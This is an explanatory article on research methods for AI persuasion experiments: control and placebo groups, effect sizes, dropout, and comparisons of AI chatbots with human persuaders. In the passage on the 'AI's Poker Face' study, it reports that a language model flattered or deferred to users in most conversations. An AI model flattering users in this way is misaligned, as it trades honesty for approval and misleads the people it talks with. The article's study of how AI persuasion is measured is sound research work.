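# Controls, demand effects and durability in measuring how persuasive AI is

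## What a persuasion experiment on an AI system measures

An AI persuasion experiment is a randomised study of whether an AI system can change what people say they think. Some participants talk with a chatbot that argues for a position, others do something else, and the researchers then compare the two groups' opinions. The chatbot usually runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to write fluent replies. Political scientists ran similar experiments earlier on campaign advertisements and doorstep canvassing, and the AI studies use the same methods and have most of the same problems.

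The result is usually a single number. For example, a ten-minute conversation might move people nine points on a 100-point scale. To interpret that number correctly, readers need to know a little statistics and exactly what the researchers compared.

A persuasion experiment is meant to measure a change in attitude, meaning a person's favourable or unfavourable view of something, here usually a policy. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they record where the person puts a slider between "strongly oppose" and "strongly support" and treat that position as the attitude.

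### How a typical study runs

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so there were only 42,357 separate individuals. The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant first passed a short writing test and read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model. The software then picked an issue at random. The participant answered three questions about it on a 0–100 scale and explained the answers in a text box.

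The experiment then randomly assigned participants to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that had none. In the persuasion group, the model was instructed to argue for a fixed position. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

Researchers were still using this design in late 2026. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants state a belief, talk for at least three exchanges with a model that tries to change it, and state the belief again. The researchers randomised whether participants received a warning about the AI. The control group also had the persuasive conversation, but without the warning, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the warning. The word "control" in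 an abstract is therefore not enough to tell which effect a study measured.

### From two averages to an effect

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in traits the researchers measured (age, party) and in traits they didn't (mood, stubbornness). If the final answers differ by more than chance would produce, something about the treatment caused the difference.

In principle each participant has two possible final answers: the one they would give after the persuasive conversation, Y(1), and the one they would give after the control activity, Y(0). The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever see it, because each person goes through only one of the two. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all participants is the average treatment effect, and a randomised experiment can estimate that:

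estimated effect = mean final answer in the persuasion group − mean final answer in the control group

Hackenburg and colleagues define their persuasive effect this way and report it in percentage points, where one point is one step on the 0–100 scale.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group at 53. The effect is 62 − 53 = 9 points. The persuasion group moved by 12 points, but the control group moved by 3 without hearing an argument.

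Those 3 points can come from several places. Writing out a reason makes people think, and people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. If the researchers admitted only people who scored low the first time, some of them scored low by chance and will tend to score higher the second time, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). In a study with no control group, all of this looks like persuasion, and you can't tell from the before-and-after scores whether it accounts for 3 of the 12 points or all of them.

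In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six LLMs. Most discussed policy proposals, while about a quarter, the controls, discussed travel. Half of the policy topics concerned chatbots, so simply using one could well have shifted the answers. Opinions were more spread out after the policy conversations than before. This increase was statistically significant on its own, but not when compared with the change in the travel group. Without that group, the study would have appeared to show that chatbots polarise people.

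Random assignment rarely produces exactly equal groups, so most researchers also adjust for the pre-treatment answer. Suppose the persuasion group in the example had started at 51. Part of its lead at the end would then come from its lead at the start. The adjusted effect is (62 − 53) − b × (51 − 50), where b is how much higher the final answer tends to be for each extra point on the first one. If b is 0.9, the effect drops from 9 to 8.1.

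In a large experiment this correction is small, and the main benefit is precision. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after a spoken conversation with an LLM. Among the controls, who only recorded their own views, the two answers correlated at 0.94. Squaring that gives 0.88, so the first answer accounts for about 88 per cent of the variation in the second. Removing that variation with a regression leaves far less noise, which makes an effect easier to detect.

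### How much of the number could be luck

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports figures typical of 0–100 policy sliders. The mean was 50.06 before the conversation, with a standard deviation of 25.69, and 60.73 after it, with a standard deviation of 27.08. With this much spread, answers of 25 and 75 are not unusual, and an effect of 9 points is about a third of a standard deviation.

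An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that a fifth of people moved 45 and the rest did not move. The average also depends on who is in the sample, since someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise only five points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations had an average effect of 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the position.

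A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 26 points, the interval around the 9-point effect runs from about 6.7 to 11.3. If people's first and final answers correlate at 0.9, adjusting for the first answers narrows the interval to about 8 to 10.

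Published results often give a standard error, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges, against a control group that watched an unrelated video. The effect on an index of three immigration questions was 0.363 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.027, which gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.42. The lowest and highest answers on that scale are four points apart, so 0.363 is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. The chatbot also raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. Both figures are valid, but they aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average change in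 position on a scale and the second is a change in the share of people who support a policy.

The interval accounts only for chance in who was assigned to which group, not for the possibility that the researchers tried twenty analyses and reported the best one. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers deposit a public, dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all three experiments and marked the analyses they thought of later. A preregistered study can still have a bad control group.

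Random assignment protects the comparison only while people stay in the study. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants in these experiments dropped out after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers therefore reran the analysis as if every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the key results held.

### Ratings, attitudes, behaviour and influence

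People call a chatbot "persuasive" when its arguments get high ratings, when it changes the attitudes people state, when it changes what people do, or when it has influence in the world. The research literature also mixes these meanings. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve estimates from studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. Eight are based on stated attitudes, two on ratings of the messages, one on what people intended to do and one on what they did.

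Ratings are the cheapest to collect, and some AI developers have used them in their own risk assessments. But they are a poor guide to measured change, a criticism Chen and colleagues base partly on a 2018 review by Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasive communication. O'Keefe looked at 151 pairs of messages and found that the better-rated message was also the more effective one in 58 per cent of them, a rate he could not distinguish from chance.

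Expertise doesn't seem to help people judge which messages persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 campaign professionals and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and so did highly experienced practitioners. Predicting a message's effect on other people differs slightly from rating the message, but both draw on the same intuition about what sounds convincing.

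The AI studies show the same gap. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the six models very differently, with GPT-5 well below the others on most qualities, but the researchers found no overall difference in how the models changed opinions. Frantzi and colleagues told the model to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, told it to argue that feminism had gone too far, or gave it no position. On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), the effects were −0.96, +0.38 and −0.37 respectively, but participants' ratings of how persuasive the model had been did not differ between the three conditions.

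That experiment also offers weak evidence about why. Conversations in which the model flattered or deferred to the user were rated more persuasive, but flattery had no detectable association with opinion change. The evidence is weak because the model behaved this way in 87 to 98 per cent of conversations, leaving few others for comparison. Still, it is consistent with the idea that ratings reflect whether people enjoyed a message or already agreed with it, and that people who already agree have the least room to change their opinion.

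Choosing a message by its ratings can mean choosing the less persuasive one, even though, as defenders of ratings point out, people who rate a message highly often do move more. Suppose three people read message A and three other people read message B. Readers of A rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 and move by 2, 6 and 10 points. Readers of B rate it 3, 5 and 7 and move by 4, 8 and 12. Across the six readers, rating and movement correlate at 0.83. But A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and B the larger average movement (8 points against 6), so choosing by ratings would produce two points less movement on average.

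Whether ratings of persuasiveness predict actual persuasion is still disputed. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites a randomised study by Ma and colleagues in which adverts against vaping that got higher ratings also left people less susceptible to vaping much later. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found several messages that people rated as more persuasive than a control message. But when the studies measured intentions, all four messages tested beat seeing no message, and none consistently beat a standard public health notice. Perhaps ratings can rank messages in some fields, but a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't convert into any number of points of attitude change, which is what the argument about AI persuasion is about.

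The link between attitudes and behaviour looks better, at least for ranking messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, a review of 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore probably use an attitude experiment to choose between two messages, but not to estimate how many votes a 9-point shift on a slider is worth.

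Influence in the world also depends on how many people the message reaches. Chen and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and an experiment that assigns people to a conversation measures only acceptance. If a conversation moves people 9 points and 2 per cent of the electorate would ever have that conversation, the average opinion in the electorate moves by 0.18 points. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale up.

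There are three reasons to doubt a headline number even as a measure of stated attitudes, whether on the day or later, and a narrow confidence interval removes none of them. The control group's task may have been so unlike the treatment that the measured difference includes the effect of chatting with an AI at all, whatever it argued. Participants may have worked out what the researchers hoped to find and changed their ratings to oblige them. The change may also have been real at the end of the survey but mostly gone a few weeks later.

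## Choosing a placebo condition

A placebo condition is a control activity that resembles the treatment in format but leaves out the persuasive content. Researchers use one to remove nonspecific effects, which come from incidental features of the treatment, such as ten minutes of attention or the experience of chatting with an AI, rather than from its arguments. If any pleasant conversation makes people a little more agreeable, a control group that chats pleasantly about dogs will become more agreeable too, so the difference between the groups won't include that change.

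Placebo conditions come from medicine. In a drug trial, the control group swallows a pill that looks like the drug but lacks the active ingredient. Patients don't know which pill they have, so the clinic visit, the doctor's attention and the hope of getting better are the same in both groups. Any remaining difference between the groups comes from the ingredient.

Surveys have no equivalent of an inert pill, because any text or conversation has a subject that might affect the opinion researchers are measuring. Participants also know whether they spent ten minutes hearing the case for net zero or chatting about dogs. And while a pharmacologist can point to the molecule that is supposed to work, a persuasion researcher has to decide what counts as the active ingredient. The back-and-forth of a conversation is incidental if the question is whether an AI's arguments are any good, but it is part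 of the treatment if the question is what happens when a campaign puts a chatbot on its website.

### What each kind of control subtracts

To compare the possible control activities, it helps to break a participant's answer after the persuasive conversation into parts:

final answer = start + task + chat + issue + side

*Start* is the answer the person would give if the survey asked the question twice with nothing in between. *Task* is the effect of spending time on any activity between the two questions, *chat* is the effect of talking with an AI, *issue* is the effect of thinking and learning about the issue, and *side* is the effect of hearing the case for only one side. Subtracting the control group's result removes any of these parts that the control activity includes.

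| Control activity | What remains in the difference |
| --- | --- |
| No task | task + chat + issue + side |
| Unrelated text or video | chat + issue + side |
| Chat with an AI on a neutral topic | issue + side |
| Balanced chat on the issue | side |
| Unmodified chatbot, on the issue | side, minus the chatbot's usual lean |

If the control group does no task, the difference between the treatment and control groups estimates the total effect of having the persuasive conversation. Giving the control group an unrelated text or video removes the effects of the time and tedium of a survey task, but not those of interacting with an AI. A chat on a neutral topic removes those too, leaving only effects related to the issue, including the possibility that people change their minds just by thinking about it for ten minutes. If the control group has a balanced chat, in which the model sets out both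 sides, the difference estimates what one-sidedness adds. If the control group discusses the issue with an unmodified chatbot that has no instructions to persuade, the difference estimates what those instructions add to the chatbot's usual effect.

An unmodified chatbot can also shift opinions. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the models were not told to persuade, and the shifts were modest compared with those in studies where models are. Still, 44 per cent of the people who discussed US political issues reported that the conversation had changed their views, and opinions moved significantly more than in the control group. A persuasive chatbot that moves opinions 9 points more than a neutral chat could therefore show an effect well under 9 points when compared with an unmodified chatbot that leans the same way, or more than 9 points when compared with one that leans the other way.

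The sum is a simplification, because the parts may interact. For example, people may be more receptive to an argument when they meet it in conversation. A chat about dogs contains no argument, so the difference between the two conditions would include all of that extra effect, and it would be mistaken for the strength of the arguments.

### When both 11 points and 9 points are right

Suppose an experiment has three groups that all start at an average of 50 on a 100-point scale. One group has no task and ends at 50. Another chats with an AI about a neutral topic and ends at 52. The last has a persuasive chat and ends at 61.

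The effect is 11 points (61 − 50) compared with no task and 9 points (61 − 52) compared with the neutral chat. The 2-point difference (52 − 50) is the effect of chatting with an AI about nothing in particular.

A regulator who wants to know how much a campaign would gain by getting people to use its chatbot instead of doing something else should use 11, since those people would get both the chat and the arguments. A researcher who wants to know whether the arguments persuade should use 9. Quoting 11 as the effect of the arguments overstates that effect by more than a fifth.

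The 2-point effect of chatting is harder to establish than the 9-point or 11-point difference. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 26, the 95 per cent interval around a difference of 2 runs from about −0.3 to 4.3, so the effect would not be distinguishable from zero. If first answers correlate at 0.9 with final ones, adjusting for them narrows the interval to between 1 and 3. A study needs a large sample to show that nonspecific effects are small.

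### Averaging over many placebos

The subject of a placebo text can affect an experiment's result. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published survey experiments and found that researchers used placebos inconsistently and with little evidence to guide them. They propose using a great many placebo texts and averaging over them, because researchers who don't know which nonspecific effects a placebo is supposed to remove can't know which single text will remove them.

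The researchers used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on a large collection of web pages, to generate about 5,000 short texts in the style of news stories. The survey software gave each person in the placebo group one of these texts at random. Two experiments with 2,975 participants then compared people who read a persuasive text, people who read a placebo, and a "pure control" group who saw only the words "Please continue."

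One experiment used a text arguing that forgiving student loans would harm the economy. The other used two versions of a story about the Ku Klux Klan asking to hold a rally at Ohio State University, one stressing free speech and the other public safety. Participants then rated their support for loan forgiveness, or for allowing the rally, on a seven-point scale.

The free-speech story had an effect of 0.22 standard deviations against the pure control and 0.19 against the placebos. The effect of the public-safety story was 0.13 against the pure control and 0.10 against the placebos, while the student-loan text had an effect of 0.12 against both. The effects of the two rally stories were 0.03 smaller against the placebos because people who had read a random text differed by that amount from people who had read nothing. The public-safety effect was statistically significant against the pure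 control but not against the placebos.

Chance could easily have produced the 0.03, so these experiments don't establish that reading a random text changes anyone's opinion. They do show that the choice of baseline can decide whether a result gets reported as a finding. The placebos were also imperfect copies of the format. Participants found them less convincing as news than the treatment texts, although Porter and Velez report that a majority were at least moderately confident that the stories were genuine.

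Arithmetic supports averaging over several placebo texts more strongly than these results do. Suppose placebo text *j* shifts answers by b + e(j), where b is the shift all the texts share and e(j) is specific to that text, typically about 2 points. If everyone in the placebo group reads the same text, the estimate is off by around 2 points, and recruiting more participants won't reduce that error. With eight texts the typical error falls to 2/√8, or 0.7 points, and with 5,000 it falls to 0.03.

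But averaging does not reduce b. For *Improving Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Crabtree and Marx had GPT-2 write 1,083,750 possible placebos, 250 from each of 4,335 opening phrases, and measured how positive or negative each one was. The tone varied enormously with the race, gender, religion, sexual orientation, politics or home state mentioned in the opening phrase. It also varied more than in GPT-2's training text, so the model had exaggerated the biases in its source. If a corpus of placebos is negative about immigrants on average, it is slightly persuasive as a baseline for a study of immigration attitudes, and adding another thousand texts from the same model won't remove that bias. Crabtree and Marx advise caution, and they built a tool to reduce these biases. A current model would write far more believable placebos than GPT-2 did, but researchers would have to check those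 for a shared bias too.

### What control groups did in the AI studies

In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the control group chatted about travel with the same six models as the other participants and rated the same proposals. The controls needed the same experience of using a chatbot because six of the twelve policy topics, covering 34 of the 65 proposals, were about chatbots.

The study's main claim depends on the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues compared opinion change after the chats with opinion change in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads briefing material, discusses the issue and then answers again. Among people who discussed policy with a model, the pattern of change resembled that in the polls (p = 0.02 for general political questions and 0.01 for questions about chatbots). Among people who discussed travel, the researchers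 found no evidence of a resemblance (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so they concluded that discussing the issue had produced the resemblance in the policy group. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third the size of the policy group, so a weak resemblance would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing than significant results in one and non-significant results in the other.

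Chen and colleagues used an unrelated video as the placebo for a chat, so in the terms above, their chatbot effect still contains *chat*. Their design offers some reassurance that *chat* was small. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the tuition policy, for which an unrelated video is a good match, had an effect of 0.349 points on the five-point scale, against 0.363 for the chatbot. If chatting itself had been very persuasive, the chatbot's arguments must have been much weaker than the teacher's to produce such similar totals, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

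In the same experiment, half of the chatbots introduced themselves as human and half as AI. The difference in effect was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.033, which gives a confidence interval of about 1.6 points either way on a 100-point scale. So believing they were talking to a machine, an obvious candidate for a nonspecific effect, made little or no difference to participants' opinions about tuition fees.

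In the *Science* paper on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the control group a placebo. The supplement describes it, but the paper's phrase "in which there was no persuasive conversation" could easily suggest that the controls did nothing. In the second and third experiments, every control participant chatted with GPT-4o about one of eight topics: dogs, cats, office work, home work, digital books, physical books, iPhones or Android phones. In the first experiment, four fifths of the controls had a non-political chat and the other fifth read a non-political message. The headline effects therefore already exclude most of the effect of chatting itself.

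The fifth of control participants who only read something make little difference to the estimated effect. If chatting with an AI by itself moved people by 2 points, including these readers would raise the estimate by 0.4 points. Comparing them with the control participants who chatted would also give a direct estimate of what chatting does.

The controls also did not always talk to the same models as the treatment group. In the first experiment, both groups talked to the same range of models, from very weak to very strong. In the later two, all the controls talked to GPT-4o, even though some of the persuasion came from other models, such as Grok-3. The effect reported for Grok-3 therefore includes any effect of chatting with Grok-3 rather than GPT-4o, whatever the topic.

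Two other features of that study would have kept nonspecific effects small with any control group. The researchers balanced the issue stances politically, so if chatting with an AI nudged everyone slightly to the left, it would raise agreement with some stances and lower agreement with others. They also worded one of the three questions in reverse ("This policy would be a bad idea"). If a pleasant chat makes people move every slider up by 6 points, scores on the two ordinary questions rise by 6, the score on the reversed one falls by 6, and the average rises by only 2.

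Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, again used a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic as the placebo. Compared with this placebo, AI persuaders moved opinions by 13.9 points on average across the first two experiments, and ordinary people acting as persuaders moved them by 4.7 points in the first. The placebo is a better control for the AI than for the humans, because talking to a stranger differs from talking to ChatGPT in more than the arguments heard. This makes the 4.7 harder to interpret by itself, but it doesn't affect the gap between AI and humans, because the control group's average cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other.

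The last experiment in that paper measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. A friendly conversation on any topic could easily make people more generous, so a placebo chat matters more for this outcome than for an opinion about transport policy. The AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence over that placebo, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

An older approach, now mainly of historical interest, is the one Anthropic used in 2024, which took the control measurement from indisputable factual claims. If the claim is that water freezes at 0 °C, nearly everyone agrees completely both before and after reading about it. A result near zero then shows that people weren't changing their answers at random. But on a contested policy people hesitate, reconsider and answer a little differently the second time, and a question with only one sensible answer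 can't detect this. Subtracting the control therefore removes almost nothing, and the result is close to a plain before-and-after comparison. Chen and colleagues credit Anthropic with measuring changes in opinion instead of ratings, but found the rest of the design unclear. For instance, the people who read human-written arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than those who read AI-written ones.

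### When the placebo moves people

A shift in the placebo group becomes a problem when the placebo's own content causes it. In the three-group example, the neutral chat moved people by 2 points, and subtracting those 2 points was correct because the persuasive chat presumably did the same. Now suppose the issue is fossil fuels and the neutral topic is travel. Talking about flights reminds people of the climate and raises their support for emission targets by a further 3 points, so the placebo group ends at 55. The measured effect is then 61 − 55 = 6 points, although the arguments still move people by 9. An annoying placebo that leaves people at 48 would instead raise the measured effect to 13 points.

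This is plausible in the study by Hewitt and colleagues, which used travel as its only placebo topic and included four proposals on fossil-fuel emission targets and eight on alternative energy. Nothing in their results suggests that travel caused a problem, but that is hard to check with only one placebo topic.

A no-task group would show that the placebo had changed people's attitudes, but using several placebo topics can show why. If participants average 52 on the attitude scale after chats about dogs, books and phones but 55 after a chat about travel, the travel topic is the outlier. The *Science* study chose among eight topics at random, so if one topic happens to shift views on an issue, it affects only an eighth of the control group.

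### Differences in length and enjoyment

A placebo conversation may be shorter or duller than a persuasive one, even with the same chat window and model, because people can run out of things to say about a topic like cats. If the persuasive chats last fourteen minutes and the placebo chats five, the difference in outcomes between the groups still includes some of the effect of spending more time on the task.

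When persuasive and placebo conversations differ in length, comparing only those of similar length makes the comparison worse, because how long someone stays depends on how they are taking the argument. If people who dislike being argued with leave after two turns, the long persuasive chats are left with patient or sympathetic people, while the long placebo chats are left with people who like the placebo topic. Random assignment no longer makes these groups comparable. It is better to set the same minimum number of turns for both groups beforehand, choose placebo topics that people enjoy discussing, and report how long each group talked and how much they liked it.

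Some evidence suggests that the amount of conversation alone does not change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of their AI that had to write short messages at human speed. People exchanged almost as many turns with it as with the unrestricted version (6.4 against 6.5), but it moved them 4.2 points less. They also rated their enjoyment 6.4 points lower on a 100-point scale, which may explain part of the difference. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned were lower still, both by about 11.8 points.

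### Dropout when the tasks differ

A persuasive conversation can make people quit a study when a chat about books would not. Suppose half the participants support a policy at 70, half oppose it at 30, and the persuasion has no effect. If a fifth of the opponents in the persuasion group quit in irritation and nobody else leaves, that group's average rises from 50 to 52.2. The researchers would measure a 2.2-point effect caused entirely by people leaving. Adjusting for participants' first answers corrects the error in this example, but not in cases where the people who leave differ in ways those answers don't reveal, such as how stubborn they are.

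According to the supplement to the *Science* study, 3.1 per cent of both the controls and the people who talked with GPT-4o dropped out in the first conversation of the first experiment. The figure was 10.6 per cent among those who talked with the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, presumably because they found the conversation tedious. In the second experiment, 1.5 per cent of the controls dropped out, compared with 4.9 per cent of the people assigned to GPT-4.5.

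If a study measures an effect of 10 points but an extra 3.4 per cent of the persuasion group drops out, the effect for everyone depends on how those extra leavers would have responded. It is about 9.7 points if they would not have moved at all, and about 9 if they would all have moved 20 points in the opposite direction. Dropout of this size could therefore account for a one-point difference between two models, but not for a ten-point effect.

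### How a placebo helps when people refuse the treatment

Almost everyone who is asked to chat in a paid survey does so. Outside paid surveys, most people decline, and a placebo then has a second use, unrelated to nonspecific effects. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) develops this use for door-to-door canvassing.

Suppose canvassers reach 20 per cent of the people they try to visit, and a visit raises support by 5 percentage points among those it reaches. Across everyone assigned to a visit, support rises by 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. The researchers can't compare the people who opened the door with the whole control group, because people who open doors differ from people who don't, and nobody knows which people in the control group would have opened theirs. They have to compare the full groups, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about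 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers reached everyone, 3,200 would be enough. An effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many responses to detect (1/0.20²).

A placebo identifies the people in the control group who would have opened the door to the persuasive appeal. Canvassers visit both groups, bring the control group an unrelated appeal, and note who opens the door. The researchers survey only those people and estimate the effect among people who accept the contact when it is offered (the complier average causal effect). Broockman and colleagues assume $3 for each attempted visit and $5 for each survey response, so the study without a placebo would cost $520,000. The placebo version needs 3,200 people who open the door, which takes 16,000 attempts. It would cost $48,000 for visits and $16,000 for surveys, or $64,000 in all.

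Those sums assume that everyone answers the survey. Broockman and colleagues found that in more realistic settings, a placebo alone often saves little. They recommend combining it with an online survey, a baseline survey before treatment, and an index of several questions. In their main example, the cost falls from over $1,000,000 with none of the four practices to about $20,000 with all of them. Only two of the twelve earlier field experiments they list where a placebo would have been possible used one.

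A placebo works only if the same kinds of people accept both invitations. In a chatbot study, the invitation must therefore be identical in both groups, with the topic revealed only after someone has started. If one group is invited to discuss immigration and the other to discuss dogs, different people will accept. Suppose the invitations are identical, 40 per cent of people accept, and the effect on those who chat is 9 points. The placebo lets researchers measure that effect by comparing only the people who chat. Without it, they have to compare everyone invited, which dilutes the effect to 3.6 points and means they need about six times as many survey responses to detect it.

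### Matching the placebo to the question

The control group should get whatever the study wants to compare the AI with. To measure the effect of a campaign that would otherwise leave people alone, the control group should get no task. To measure the power of an AI's arguments, it should chat with the same model, under the same conditions, about several unrelated topics. If the worry is that someone might secretly instruct a popular chatbot to take sides, the control should be the same chatbot without that instruction, even though it may also change people's views. Comparing the AI with static texts, advertisements or human persuaders instead tests which persuader or format works better. If resources allow, a study should include both a no-task group and a placebo group, because otherwise readers have to guess how much the choice of control changes the estimate, as with the 2-point gap between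 11 and 9.

Even a perfectly matched placebo does not remove demand effects, because participants who have just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers hope for, unlike those who talked about an unrelated topic such as dogs.

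## Comparison conditions that show what does the persuading

A placebo group can show how far a conversation with an AI moved people, but not whether a leaflet would have moved them as far. To test that, researchers add a comparison condition, a second persuasive treatment such as a static text, a campaign advertisement or a human persuader. If the AI group ends at 61, the leaflet group at 58 and the placebo group at 52, the AI's effect is 9 points and the leaflet's is 6, so the AI adds 3 points to what a campaign could already achieve with a leaflet.

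The placebo group's average cancels out of that 3-point gap, so a study without a placebo can still rank two persuaders, but it can't show that either works.

To explain a difference between two arms (groups assigned to different conditions), researchers need arms that differ in one feature only. Suppose an AI chat beats a leaflet by a human campaigner by 4 points. The AI may argue better than the campaigner, or chatting may work better than reading. Separating these takes four arms, with made-up effects here:

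| | Human persuader | AI persuader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static text | 6 points | 7 points |
| Live chat | 7 points | 10 points |

In this example the AI leads by 1 point in text and by 3 in chat. A study that compared only the human leaflet with the AI chat would find a 4-point gap, and readers would probably credit all of it to the AI.

### Conversation against static text

In the *Science* study on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved people by 6.1 points on the 100-point scale, and its conversations moved people 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved people by 6.9 points, and its conversations 3.60 points more. The messages, which take about a minute to read, had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

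The same model wrote the text and held the conversation, so authorship can't explain the gap. But the conversations took longer, could include more information and responded to what each person wrote, and any of these could have produced the extra 3 points. A stricter test would have people read the AI's side of somebody else's conversation, which would keep the length and the information but remove the exchange.

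*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) instead held the arguments fixed. Participants received the same list of arguments about immigration from a chatbot, from a human persuader offered a $1 bonus for success, or in a static text. The aim was to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale. All three groups moved towards the middle on average, and readers of the text moved furthest, but no difference between the groups was statistically significant. The experiment had no placebo, and people who start at the end of a scale can only move towards the middle, so some of the movement may not have been persuasion.

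Walter's result is compatible with a real advantage for conversation. He had about 280 people in each group. With groups of that size and a standard deviation of 26 on a 100-point scale, the 95 per cent interval around a raw difference is about 4.3 points either way, too wide to rule out a 3-point advantage. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues can't rule one out either. It found no significant difference between eight estimates from single messages and four from interactive conversations, but its interval runs from an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations for single messages to one of 0.20 for conversation, and 3 points on a typical slider is only about 0.12 standard deviations. Those estimates also compare AI with human persuaders, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of format.

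### AI against human persuaders

The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans is Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the three experiments on attitudes, software matched each participant in real time with a human persuader, an AI persuader or the placebo chat. The persuasive conversations were each about one of ten UK policy positions and lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

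The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 laypeople to find the best. The 56 competitive debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

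| Human persuaders | Effect over placebo chat | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters has a 95 per cent interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. That lead uses the AI's average effect across all three experiments; in the first experiment alone, it was 6.0 points. The figure for coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, so the fair comparison is between a lead of 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

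The researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader, and none exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, from a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. The AI was also more persuasive than the humans on all ten policy positions.

The chat rules may have held the humans back a little. Nobody could paste in prepared text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The researchers needed the ban on pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human arms, but a real campaign could give its volunteers ready-made answers. The results apply to people writing messages live to strangers in a text chat.

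### What happened when the AI had to write like a human

The AI won in these comparisons, but it differed from the debaters in many ways at once. Most obviously, it wrote more and replied faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

In the second experiment, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours with a tool that let them chat with the AI, reread their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant. Another arm used AI models restricted to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed.

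Speed is easy to control, because software can hold a reply back. Length is harder, because models only loosely follow an instruction to write 51 words. The researchers therefore adjusted the instruction every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. If a model has averaged 57 words after 40 per cent of the conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 57) / 0.6 = 47 words. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

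The restriction reduced the AI's persuasiveness by 4.2 points (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 5.5). The restricted AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6), so the restriction removed all of the AI's lead, to within about two points.

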